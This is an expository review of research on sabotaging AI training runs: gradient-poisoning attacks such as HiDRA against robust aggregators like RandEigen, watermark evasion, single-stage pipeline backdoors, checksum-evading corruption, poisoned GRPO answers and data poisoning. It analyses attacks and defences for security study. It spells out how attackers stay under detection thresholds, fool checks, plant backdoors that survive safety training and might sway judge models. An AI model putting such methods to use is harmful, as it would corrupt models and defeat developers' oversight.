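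In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) draw a much broader conclusion from such results, arguing that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. Training consists of estimating one average gradient after another, so securing it is unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely, and the known limits on that task get worse as the number of weights and the differences between contributors grow. Both problems are severe for language. People complete "Republicans are" in different ways, and most sentences are rare, so even honest data produce many outliers. Each person also writes far fewer words than a large model has weights, so the gradient from one person's text is very noisy. Social media conversations, which many different people write, made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language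 model.

This argument applies much better to the strangers who write training data than to the machines that process it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves contrast user-generated data with data from sensors that a trustworthy owner audits. A company's own workers, which all draw on one shuffled dataset, are more like the sensors. The mathematical limits also apply only to rules that use nothing but the gradients or data points, while a developer can check where a document came from and test the finished model. The results give good reason to expect that security will reduce accuracy somewhat, but they don't establish by how much.

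### The square root of the number of weights

Small errors add up across a large gradient. In the imaginary run, the attackers could shift a coordinate-wise median by about 0.02 standard deviations. If they do this to every weight, Pythagoras' theorem gives the total distance:

total shift = 0.02 × √(number of weights)

This is 0.04 standard deviations for a model with four weights, 20 for one with a million, and 20,000 for one with a trillion.

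The random differences between honest gradients also add up across the weights, so the shift is still only 2 percent of their total spread. But each honest worker deviates in a different direction, while the attackers all push in the same one. If the entries of an honest gradient vary independently, honest workers differ by only about one standard deviation along any single direction, whereas the result is off by 20,000 standard deviations along the attackers' direction.

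Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, therefore compare the bias with the honest spread along the direction in which honest gradients vary most. On this measure, the guarantees for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median weaken in proportion to the square root of the number of weights. That factor is about 33,000 for a model with 2³⁰ weights (roughly a billion) and a million for a model with a trillion. Lee and colleagues call such rules weak, and call a rule strong only if its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of weights. The example with zeros and ones had only one direction, so the ideal guarantee would be about 0.1 standard deviations for ten attackers in 1,000.

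### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

An attack that is hard to notice in any single coordinate can be obvious across all of them. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the attackers send a value one standard deviation above the average for each. Each value is unremarkable by itself. But if the server adds up all the entries of each gradient, the honest deviations mostly cancel and the attackers' do not, so the attackers' sums are 1,000 standard deviations from everyone else's.

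Iterative filtering looks for the direction that exposes the attackers. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the procedure that strong rules have in common, and in its random version it works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
2. Measure how far each gradient lies from the average along this direction.
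3. Remove gradients at random, with a probability proportional to that distance. The most distant one always goes.
4. Repeat until the largest variance falls below a threshold, set at several times the variance of honest gradients.
5. Average the gradients that are left.

The server has to search for a new direction in each round, because the attackers may have placed their gradients in several.

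The method works because attackers cannot shift an average far without raising the variance. To move the average by a distance δ, a fraction ε of the gradients has to lie about δ/ε away, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If attackers control 1 percent of the gradients and want a shift of one standard deviation, their gradients have to lie about 100 standard deviations away, which raises the variance to about 100 times its normal value. With a threshold of nine times the honest variance, one of the values researchers have proposed, the largest shift these attackers can make without triggering the filter is about 0.28 standard deviations, however many weights the model has.

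Finding the direction is difficult because the standard method needs the covariance between every pair of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, that is a table with a trillion times a trillion entries. The computing time also grows with the cube of the number of weights. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that a single processor core needs about 150 seconds for vectors with only 10,000 entries.

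### HiDRA, an attack on gradients cut into chunks

To reduce the computation that filtering requires, earlier implementations split each gradient into chunks of 1,000 entries and filtered each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues showed that, with chunking, the error attackers can cause again grows with the square root of the gradient's dimension. In their attack, HiDRA, the attackers estimate the honest average within a chunk and all send the same vector, shifted from that average towards zero. They choose the size of the shift to keep the variance just below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing. The overall average then moves towards zero, and the model learns little from that step.

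The damage within each chunk stays inside the theoretical limit, but the attackers shift every chunk, and the total shift grows with the square root of the number of chunks. A model with a trillion weights has a billion chunks, so the total shift is about 32,000 times the shift in one chunk.

Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA on small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Accuracy fell from 94 to 7 percent on MNIST and by 62 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5 points against the same defence. When the attackers could use only the gradients from their own machines, and not those of honest workers, accuracy still fell by 86 points on MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. The attack needs a fair number of machines to do the most damage. On both datasets, accuracy dropped most sharply as the share of malicious workers rose from 10 to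 20 percent. The attack is also easy to recognise, because all the attackers send identical vectors right at the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues say that a defence built specifically against HiDRA could detect it.

They also argued that the computational problem is more general than one careless shortcut. For a certain class of inputs, they proved that anyone with a fast strong rule can also quickly find an approximate direction of greatest variance, a problem for which they knew no fast general method. Algorithms whose running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the data existed in theory, but one has a factor of 1/ε⁶ in its running time, which is a trillion for 1 percent attackers, and another requires the number of directions the attackers are using as an input.

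### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HiDRA, replied with RandEigen, a rule that keeps the filtering procedure but changes two parts of it.

First, RandEigen shrinks the gradients before searching for a direction. The server multiplies each gradient by a large table of random numbers, which produces a much shorter list and approximately preserves the distances between gradients. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, a gradient with a trillion entries becomes a list of about 2,800, short enough that the direction of greatest variance is easy to find. When RandEigen removes a short list, it also removes the corresponding full gradient. It then takes the ordinary average of the full gradients that remain.

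The other change is that RandEigen has no preset threshold for stopping. It stops when the largest variance hardly changes from one round to the next, when it has removed a fraction 5ε of the gradients, or after 2nε rounds (20 rounds for ten attackers in 1,000). The developer no longer has to know the variance of honest gradients in advance, and HiDRA has no fixed threshold to exploit.

The proof that the bias doesn't depend on the number of weights requires that fewer than one worker in twelve be Byzantine and that the server be honest. The attackers may know everything except the server's random numbers. The honest gradients must also be stable, which means roughly that leaving out any small fraction of them barely changes their average. The rare sentences that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe make this last condition somewhat less likely to hold, though large batches reduce the problem.

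The constant in the guarantee is large as well. The bias can be up to

√20 × (2/ε + 2)

times the honest standard deviation in the worst direction. For 1 percent attackers this comes to about 900, against an ideal of roughly 0.1. The formula even gives a worse result for fewer attackers, which can only be an artefact of the proof. So the theory shows that the danger stops growing with the size of the model, but it doesn't show that the remaining danger is small. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

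Lee and colleagues count ten attacks, or nine different ones, since they tried HiDRA on two kinds of task. In the main tests, a fifth of the workers were malicious:

| Test | No defence | Filtering in chunks | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA on MNIST, accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HiDRA on BERT, accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Backdoor in BERT, success rate | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
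| Time per step, MNIST without attack | under 0.01 s | 37.7 s | 2.5 s |

BERT is an older language model with about 134 million weights, which the workers trained to recognise whether a film review was positive. RandEigen stopped the other attacks too, and it kept working until about a third of the workers were malicious. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points because it removed some gradients from honest workers. It was about 15 times as fast as ordinary filtering for vectors with 1,000 entries and more than 300 times as fast at around 9,000. It still took at least 250 times as long as a plain average in the last row of the table.

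Most of these attacks send gradients that stand out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might instead bias each step only slightly and still reach its goal over the whole run.

### A watermark that survives the filter

A year later, Huang, Shao and Baluta built something very close to such an attack, though for a benign purpose, in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026). In their scenario, 30 organisations fine-tune a language model together and send their updates to a central server. Two of them want to be able to prove later that the model learned from their data, so they train on text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that only the holder of a secret key can detect. The server is the adversary and uses RandEigen to remove the pattern.

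Under plain averaging, most of the ordinary watermarks were easy to detect in the finished model, with p-values from about 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁶⁰. (The p-value is the probability that a model that never saw the watermarked text would show a pattern at least as strong.) When the server used RandEigen instead, nearly all the p-values were between 0.2 and 0.9, so it had effectively removed the watermarks.

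The new method, CamoMark, makes watermarked updates resemble normal ones. Each watermarking organisation first computes an update from its own normal data. It then slightly adjusts the numerical representation of the watermarked text, without changing the words, until the resulting gradient closely resembles the normal one. Only a small part of the watermark remains in any one round, but it points the same way each time, and training lasted 150 or 300 rounds. The watermark was detectable in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.046. Each of the two organisations could detect it on its own, although its data made up only 3.3 percent of the total. Together they made up 6.7 percent of the participants, which is within the range that RandEigen's proof covers.

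Simpler disguises did not work reliably. Mixing the watermarked update with a normal one produced a detectable watermark in only one of the six combinations. Scaling an update down, as HiDRA in effect does, isn't enough because RandEigen always removes something, and an update that points in an unusual direction is still a likely candidate for removal.

A p-value of 0.046 is weak evidence on its own, but all six results fell below 0.05, which is unlikely to be chance. The watermark is also very easy to hide, because its owner can pool faint traces from a large amount of text. A backdoor has to change what the model does when the trigger appears, and a secret loyalty has to do so across many situations. CamoMark therefore shows that information can get through a strong filter when it arrives in small, consistent portions, but not that two workers in 30 can get a backdoor or a secret loyalty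 past RandEigen. Worker momentum might narrow the gap in the filter, but CamoMark's updates deviate so little that this is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also found that when the participants' data differed, RandEigen removed every update in some rounds, leaving the server with nothing to average.

### Are false gradients a realistic threat?

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can do as much harm with data alone as a Byzantine worker can. They were responding to several researchers who had objected that the Byzantine model is unrealistic when trusted organisations run the workers.

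In their setting, each user trains a local model, and the server computes a global model that stays close to all of them. The proof turns a gradient attack into poisoned data in two steps. First, an attacker who steers the global model to a chosen target eventually sends almost the same gradient every time, and can find a fixed local model that would produce it. Second, the attacker makes a dataset from which honest training would learn that local model, for instance by having the model label many examples. The attacker can then follow the training procedure exactly, and the global model still ends up near the target.

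The conditions are restrictive. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped), so that training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The learning rate must be constant, the attack's gradients must converge, and a user with enough data must be able to determine the weights of their local model. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition, but deep neural networks generally don't, because swapping two neurons changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still applies to a network's last layer if the others are fixed. In their experiment with a simple MNIST classifier, 2,000 images they constructed were enough to overcome 60,000 honestly labelled ones.

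Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended the idea to neural networks in a worst-case setting. They started from the malicious gradient they wanted and searched for data points that would produce it. With as little as 1 percent of the data poisoned, a network did no better than random guessing.

Poisoned data can produce malicious gradients on machines that work perfectly, and robust averaging between workers won't stop them. Shuffling the dataset spreads the poisoned examples evenly, so all the workers' gradients are contaminated in the same way and comparing them doesn't expose the attack. The filter would have to compare the gradients of individual examples. Lee and colleagues did this in two small tests on MNIST, where RandEigen reduced the success rates of two poisoning attacks from 87 to 4 percent and from 93 to 3 percent.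 In a large run, however, training software normally adds up the examples' gradients without storing them separately.

### Fitting a robust rule into a training cluster

Robust averaging fits large clusters poorly, even for its original purpose of catching a minority of bad machines. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 separate gradients take up 2,000 terabytes. Each worker already holds one, but no machine could collect them all. Workers could still compute a median if each took a thousandth of the weights, received the other workers' values for that slice, and processed them in small blocks. This would send about as much data in total as AllReduce, although engineers would lose the benefit of adding gradients together inside the network. But the median is one of the weak rules. RandEigen has to evaluate each gradient as a whole, and in a large cluster no machine has a whole gradient.

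In Meta's system, for example, GPUs in the same position exchange only their own slice, so the most convenient place for a filter would be at each position. But this would filter each slice separately, which is the mistake that HiDRA exploits. With 2,500 GPUs per copy, there would be 2,500 chunks, and the attackers' combined shift could be 50 times what they can achieve in one chunk.

RandEigen's random shrinking might avoid the need to send every gradient separately. Each GPU could shrink its own slice, and the GPUs of a copy could add up their short lists to get the list for the whole gradient. A filter would then need only about 2,800 numbers per copy. Once it had chosen which copies to drop, those copies would contribute zeros to an ordinary AllReduce. This would require little communication, but it would rely on each GPU to report honestly on its own gradient. A compromised GPU could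 submit a short list computed from an honest gradient and then add a false gradient to the sum. To prevent this, other machines would have to compute the short lists from the gradients they receive, which again requires sending every gradient separately.

Bareilles and colleagues mention bucketing, a compromise that averages the gradients of small groups of workers and then applies the robust rule to the group averages. With 1,000 workers in 200 groups of five, the cluster would have to keep only 200 gradients separate. Ten attackers could spoil at most ten groups, or 5 percent, which is below RandEigen's limit of one in twelve. In 50 groups of 20, they could spoil up to 20 percent, and RandEigen's proof would no longer apply.

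Very large models have few workers. If a cluster has only 40 copies of the model and one is compromised, the unavoidable worst-case error is 16 percent of the honest spread, which is tolerable because it is about as large as the ordinary sampling error. But RandEigen removes at least one gradient at every step, even without an attack, and with 40 copies this discards at least 2.5 percent of the run's computation. The developer would give up that computation for a method with little testing at scale. The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was BERT. Huang and colleagues used models with up to a billion weights but trained only small add-on matrices, so the updates they filtered were far shorter than a full gradient.

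The strong guarantees also depend on an honest server. AllReduce has no server, and a compromised machine that computes the final sum for a slice can change that sum after the filter has run. The company could do the averaging on a separate group of closely guarded machines, but these would need enough network capacity to receive every gradient at every step. Someone at the company could also edit the code on these machines to switch off the filter.

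## Compromised machines in pipelines and reinforcement learning

Robust averaging works when all the workers send estimates of the same quantity, which workers in a pipeline don't do. Even if the run has several copies of the model, the workers that hold the same layers process different texts, so an average of their outputs wouldn't be the correct output for any of those texts. Robust averaging also doesn't work for some forms of reinforcement learning, because the workers send one another written answers, which can't be averaged.

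A robust rule can still combine the gradients within each stage of a pipeline, but a compromised worker can bypass it by sending false layer outputs. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studied a grid of eight model copies with 16 stages each, or 128 workers. If a worker at stage 4 sends false outputs, the workers at stages 5 to 16 of that copy correctly compute gradients from false input, and they also send a wrong error signal back to stages 1 to 3. One compromised worker therefore spoils all 16 gradients from its copy. Four compromised workers in four different copies, 3 percent of the total, would spoil half the gradients at every stage, which is enough to make every averaging rule fail.

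Dolatabadi and colleagues tried crude sabotage on a model with 600 million weights. A quarter of the workers were malicious, though only a quarter of those attacked at any one time. When they passed on zeros instead of their layers' outputs, the final loss was 11.76, compared with 3.82 without an attack. A model that gives each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability has the same loss, so the sabotaged model predicted no better than chance. Adding noise to the gradients sent back through the pipeline was nearly as destructive, with a loss of 10.81.

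### A backdoor from a single stage

Any developer would notice damage on that scale. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that controlling one stage is also enough for subversion. They divided a Llama model with about a billion weights into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. The workers then fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. An attacker in this position cannot change the training data or see the text that enters or leaves the model.

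The attacker does most of the work before the run, training a private copy of the original model to answer dangerous requests if they contain a trigger and refuse them otherwise. This training changes only the second stage's weights. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives the changes that produce the backdoor. During the real run, the attacker adds these changes to the second stage in small portions, between ordinary training steps.

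The loss on the finance conversations stayed almost the same as in a run without an attack, but with the trigger present, the share of dangerous requests that the model handled safely fell from 80 to 6 percent. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model additional safety training, and the backdoor still worked on about 60 percent of the requests. When the attacker added all the changes at the start of fine-tuning instead of gradually, the safety training removed the backdoor.

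The attack requires the complete original model, which is easy to get if the model is public. For a company's secret model, the attacker would first have to steal the weights of the other stages. The attacker must also know which layers their machine will hold, or else prepare a list of changes for every possible stage. The method starts from a finished model, so it doesn't carry over directly to pretraining, which starts from random weights.

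The pipeline in the experiment had only one worker per stage. In a cluster with several copies of the model, the uncompromised copies of the second stage would keep their correct weights. The attacker would have to get the changes into the averaged gradient, where a robust aggregation rule could limit them, or hope that the company saves its checkpoint from the compromised copy.

### Chips that return wrong numbers by accident

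Developers already have to deal with silent data corruption, the everyday version of a compromised worker. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a run at Meta on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused about 1.4 percent of the failures, or about one every eight days. Google has reported a case every one to two weeks in its clusters, and Meta (2025) put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices.

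Engineers at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, made a more detailed count in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, a run like Microsoft's, with 8,192 GPUs for three weeks, would have about two incidents. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without the detection system the engineers were testing.

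Silent errors from faulty hardware are often small. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most of the errors barely changed the gradients, yet the models could still end up with different weights. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01 percent of the resulting silent errors were infinite or invalid numbers, so a program that looks only for such values would miss the rest.

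Testing chips before a run doesn't catch every defect. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests found only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined, and Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Many defects cause errors only when the chip computes with particular numbers. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Many chips also develop defects later, and about 40 percent of the cases appeared around a year after installation.

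Engineers therefore check computations during training as well. One method uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing time:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |     row sum 41
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |     row sum 93
```

The GPU can get the same row sums with less computation. It adds up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies the first matrix by these two numbers: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 23, the first row adds up to 42 and the two results disagree. Rounding also causes small disagreements in real training, so AEGIS, the system of Lei and colleagues, repeats a suspicious computation before it reports a fault.

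Other methods compute something twice. To save memory, training software often discards the outputs of the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, and *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) also uses this repetition as a check. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86 percent in production, partly because it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

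### Why a deliberate change can pass

These checks are good at catching random faults, but an attacker can plan around them. In the example above, suppose the attacker changes 19 to 20 and 22 to 21. The first row still adds to 41. Checking the column sums too would expose this, unless the attacker also changes 43 to 42 and 50 to 51. Every row and column sum is then correct, even though all four entries are wrong. A random fault is very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

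Repeating a computation on the same machine has a similar weakness. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes part of the attention mechanism, through which a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. This method relies on the assumption that a temporary fault will not affect both computations in the same way. The assumption is reasonable for faults, but a compromised machine can make the same change twice. It can also skip the check and report that the results matched, because the checking software runs on that machine.

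An attacker can also choose where to interfere. Xia and colleagues flipped random bits in different parts of two small models. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which tokens attend to which, hardly moved the loss at first but changed the final loss the most. Random faults occur in both places, and engineers notice the conspicuous ones, so a saboteur would look for errors that hardly move the loss at first.

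### Recomputing the work on other machines

Checks that compare results between different machines are much harder to cheat. SDCHunter, a system Zheng and colleagues use to find defective GPUs after something has gone wrong, gives two groups of machines the same data and compares fingerprints of what they pass between pipeline stages. Training is 3 percent slower while the comparison runs. SDCHunter has helped engineers resolve 40 incidents at ByteDance. It works only if healthy machines produce results that are identical to the last bit, which Zheng and colleagues achieved by fixing the random seeds and the order of operations, with no measurable loss of speed.

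However, SDCHunter starts when engineers notice an anomaly, and a careful attacker tries not to cause one. A compromised machine that detected the test could also compute correctly until it was over. The developer could avoid both problems by duplicating all the work all the time, which would take up half the cluster. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared their method with this approach, which Lu and colleagues had proposed in 2024. Duplication exposed every attack but processed 6,483 tokens per second instead of 12,966.

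Comparing the results of two machines can reveal an error, but not which machine made it. A majority vote against one attacker needs three machines, and a guarantee against s attackers who might all receive the same piece of work needs 2s + 1. In the imaginary run with ten compromised workers, this means computing everything 21 times. DRACO, a method from 2018, applies the idea to gradients. Several workers process each part of the batch, and the server uses the overlap, much as an error-correcting code does, to recover the exact sum of the correct gradients. Unlike robust averaging, this leaves no bias, but it needs as many repetitions as a majority vote.

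Random recomputation is far cheaper. Suppose that other workers, chosen at random, repeat 1 percent of each worker's computations. The chance that an attacker who sends k false results escapes every check is

0.99ᵏ

This is 37 percent for 100 false results and less than 1 percent for 500, leaving out the small chance that the checking worker is also compromised. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022), Gorbunov and colleagues had randomly chosen participants recompute the gradients of others and expelled anyone caught cheating. They combined this with centred clipping, which limits the damage an attacker can do before a check.

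An attacker who returns five false results has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore reject random checks, because some attacks on pipelines do serious damage within a few steps. This objection applies less to the backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues, because the altered weights stay in place and affect every later output. A check at any later step could find the difference, but only if the checker has a trusted copy of the stage's weights. A checker that takes the weights from the compromised machine will reproduce the attacker's output exactly and find no difference.

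### SENTINEL's running averages

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to monitor a pipeline without repeating any work. All messages between stages pass through trusted machines called verifiers. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the layer outputs from all copies of the model over roughly the last ten steps, and a similar average of the gradients passed back. Honest workers' outputs differ because they process different texts, but they usually lie at a similar distance from the running average. The verifier measures this distance in four ways, including the average size of the differences and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

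SENTINEL sets the threshold from recent honest distances. Suppose their median is 1.0 and the middle half of them lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The usual rule allows 1.5 times that range's width on either side of the median, so a distance below 0.7 or above 1.3 is suspicious. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 percent. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the distance is 100 times too large, and it cancels a violation after 100 clean steps. To keep the error from spreading, the verifiers share a list of the batches a suspicious worker has handled and send stored averages in place of the affected gradients.

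The table shows results for the model with 600 million weights. The loss without an attack was 3.82.

| What the attackers sent | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as layer outputs | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Old layer outputs | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients with noise inside the normal range | 4.17–4.22 | 3.94–3.97 | 75–79% |
| Gradients with some signs flipped at random | 3.93–3.99 | 3.94–3.99 | 0% |
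| Gradients in the opposite direction | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |

SENTINEL probably misses the last two attacks because the signs of these gradients already vary a lot from one text to the next, and flipping them doesn't change their size. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, and they prove under simplified conditions that the remaining error is proportional to the detection threshold. The harm is small compared with a ruined run, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next token about 16 percent less probability on average. That could be enough for a saboteur who wants to make a competitor's model somewhat worse.

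The largest test trained a model with 4 billion weights on 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Results at intermediate sizes were uneven. With a 1.2-billion-weight model, SENTINEL caught none of the workers that added noise to their outputs. It caught all of those that sent old outputs, but nearly two thirds of the workers it flagged in that test were honest.

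Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked and kept their own running averages to imitate normal outputs while drifting towards a target. SENTINEL caught all of them. This is encouraging, but the attack was destructive, and the loss was 7.78 without any checks. An attacker with a more modest aim could more easily stay below the threshold.

The method also requires a good deal of trust. The verifiers and the workers at the first and last stages must be honest, as must every worker during the first 1,000 steps, when SENTINEL learns what is normal. Attackers must be in the minority at each stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a run can have if the organiser assigns workers to stages at random:

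attackers ≤ p × (d/2 − √(d/2 × ln(p/ε)))

Here p is the number of stages, d is the number of copies, and ε is the accepted risk that some stage loses its honest majority. With 40 copies, 16 stages and a risk of 1 percent, the formula allows 125 attackers among 640 workers. With eight copies, as in most of the experiments, the result is negative, so the formula provides no guarantee. The formula is conservative, and a small number of attackers would usually be harmless in practice.

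SENTINEL is designed for networks of volunteers, where coordinating machines already relay messages between the workers. A verifier in such a network costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. In a data centre, GPUs normally send their outputs directly to one another over very fast connections. To use SENTINEL there, a company would have to redirect or copy all this traffic, which could cost much more.

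### SENTINEL and the pipeline backdoor

Ersoy and colleagues report no test of their backdoor against SENTINEL and leave defences to future work. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL doesn't address. One reason to doubt that it would help is that the second stage in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment had only one worker, so SENTINEL's running average would consist of the attacker's own outputs and would follow the gradual changes.

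With several honest copies of the stage, the altered weights might stand out, depending on how much they change the outputs for ordinary text. Ersoy and colleagues did not measure this. The almost unchanged loss suggests that the difference may be small, but a model's internal values can shift noticeably without affecting its predictions. Either way, the verifiers would be unlikely to see the backdoor activate, because the trigger would normally be absent from the training data. The mathematical guarantee would not rule out a backdoor either, because it concerns how well the model learns its normal task, which a backdoored model can still learn well.

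Testing behaviour is more promising. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes CHORUS, which does this for organisations that fine-tune a shared model and exchange adapters (small sets of additional weights). The backdoors studied make a model refuse any request containing a trigger. Each recipient of an adapter gives it test prompts that include an example of a refusal, since a backdoored adapter imitates such examples more readily than a clean one does. The recipients then vote on whether to accept the adapter. A second test checks for refusal phrases that the adapter has memorised.

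Without a defence, the backdoor worked 48 to 63 percent of the time in the models of the attacker's neighbours. CHORUS reduced this to at most 2.2 percent and rejected no more than 4.7 percent of honest adapters. It needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours, and Biswas and colleagues tested it only on refusals. A verifier in a pipeline could not apply CHORUS to a single stage, because a stage can't answer a prompt on its own, but a developer could test the assembled model at each checkpoint. Finding Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor this way would require different tests, because it makes the model comply with requests it should refuse.

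### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a compromised machine can do its damage through text. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward. A correct answer in the right format typically gets 1 and any other answer gets 0. The training software then compares each answer with the others in its group:

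advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of twelve answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in an answer more or less likely according to that answer's advantage, so if a correct answer also contains something harmful, training makes the harmful part more likely too.

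In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) used this weakness to attack networks in which workers write answers and share them. Each worker scores all the answers and updates its own copy of the model. As with poisoned training data, comparing the honest workers' gradients doesn't reveal the attack. The problem extends beyond volunteer networks. Blagoev and colleagues note that the large-scale training system LlamaRL also has one group of machines write the answers and another update the model.

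In the main experiments, one of four workers was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion weights. The attackers altered correct solutions in ways that did not affect the reward. An irrelevant phrase that they added to the reasoning appeared in nearly all the honest workers' answers after about 40 training steps. A false sum spread to about 90 percent of the answers that Blagoev and colleagues checked for it. In programming tasks, more than half of the honest models' solutions eventually loaded a software library that an attacker could control. This may be the most worrying result, because the attacker could leave the library harmless until after the model's release. A fourth attack taught the models to write answers more than twice as long as necessary, which makes the models more expensive to run.

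Keeping the correct answers secret from the workers didn't prevent the attacks Blagoev and colleagues tried under this condition. The attackers generated several solutions to each question and assumed the most common result was correct. Having several workers answer each question helped more, because the planted phrase then failed to spread if the attackers contributed only a very small share of the answers. When each worker had its own questions, an attacker controlled every answer to its questions, and the false sum spread almost as well with fewer attackers.

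Filtering out answers with unusual rewards, as a robust averaging rule might suggest, would be a mistake. The poisoned answers earn ordinary full rewards, while early in training a rare correct answer is exactly what the model needs to learn from. Blagoev and colleagues tested two other defences:

| Attack | Checking token probabilities | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | stopped | stopped |
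| Harmful library | stopped | stopped |
| False sum | not stopped | spread at first, then disappeared |
| Overlong answers | not stopped | not stopped |

In the probability check, honest workers run each answer through their own copy of the model and reject it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This takes only one forward pass, but all the workers must have the same model. The false sum passed, probably because the wrong digit was still a fairly likely token. The overlong answers passed because the model had written them, and the attackers had generated many answers and submitted the longest correct ones.

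The judge is a separate language model with 14 billion weights that checks each answer for errors or malicious content. In a separate test, it accepted 1.5 percent of the answers with false sums and 3.8 percent of those with the planted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest, high-quality solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 96 percent of the honest solutions but also accepted 37 percent of the answers with the phrase, often without mentioning the phrase. None of the attackers tried to deceive the defences, but Blagoev and colleagues expect that an attacker could add text that persuades the judge to accept an answer.

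They suggest a stricter check for cases where the workers all have the same model and their software gives identical results on every machine. If each worker also discloses the random seed it used, another machine can regenerate the answer and compare the two word for word, which would reveal any text the attacker edited. The organiser would have to assign the seeds in advance, because otherwise an attacker could try many seeds and submit the longest answer. A company that runs the whole cluster can do this more easily than a network of volunteers, and it could limit the extra computation by regenerating only a random sample of the answers.

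## Poisoned training data and how little of it is needed

Anyone who publishes web pages can try to poison a training run without touching a machine, and robust averaging between workers won't stop them. Experiments since 2025 indicate that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough for a simple backdoor, and that the share of the data they make up matters much less than their number. Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. By that measure, large datasets seemed to be protected by their size, because an attacker would have to get 30 billion poisoned tokens into a run like Microsoft's.

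### Why clean data doesn't cancel the poison

Clean examples contain no information about what a model should do when the trigger appears. Take a very simple model that computes a single score, which is high when it shows the attacker's behaviour and low when it behaves normally:

score = a × task + b × trigger

Here "task" stands for the ordinary features of a prompt, and "trigger" is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Each training step changes b in proportion to the error multiplied by "trigger". This product is zero on a clean example, so even a million clean documents don't change the value of b that a few poisoned ones produced. The clean documents do keep the value of a low, so the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

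A real network has no separate weight for the trigger, so training on clean data also changes weights that the backdoor depends on and can slowly weaken it.

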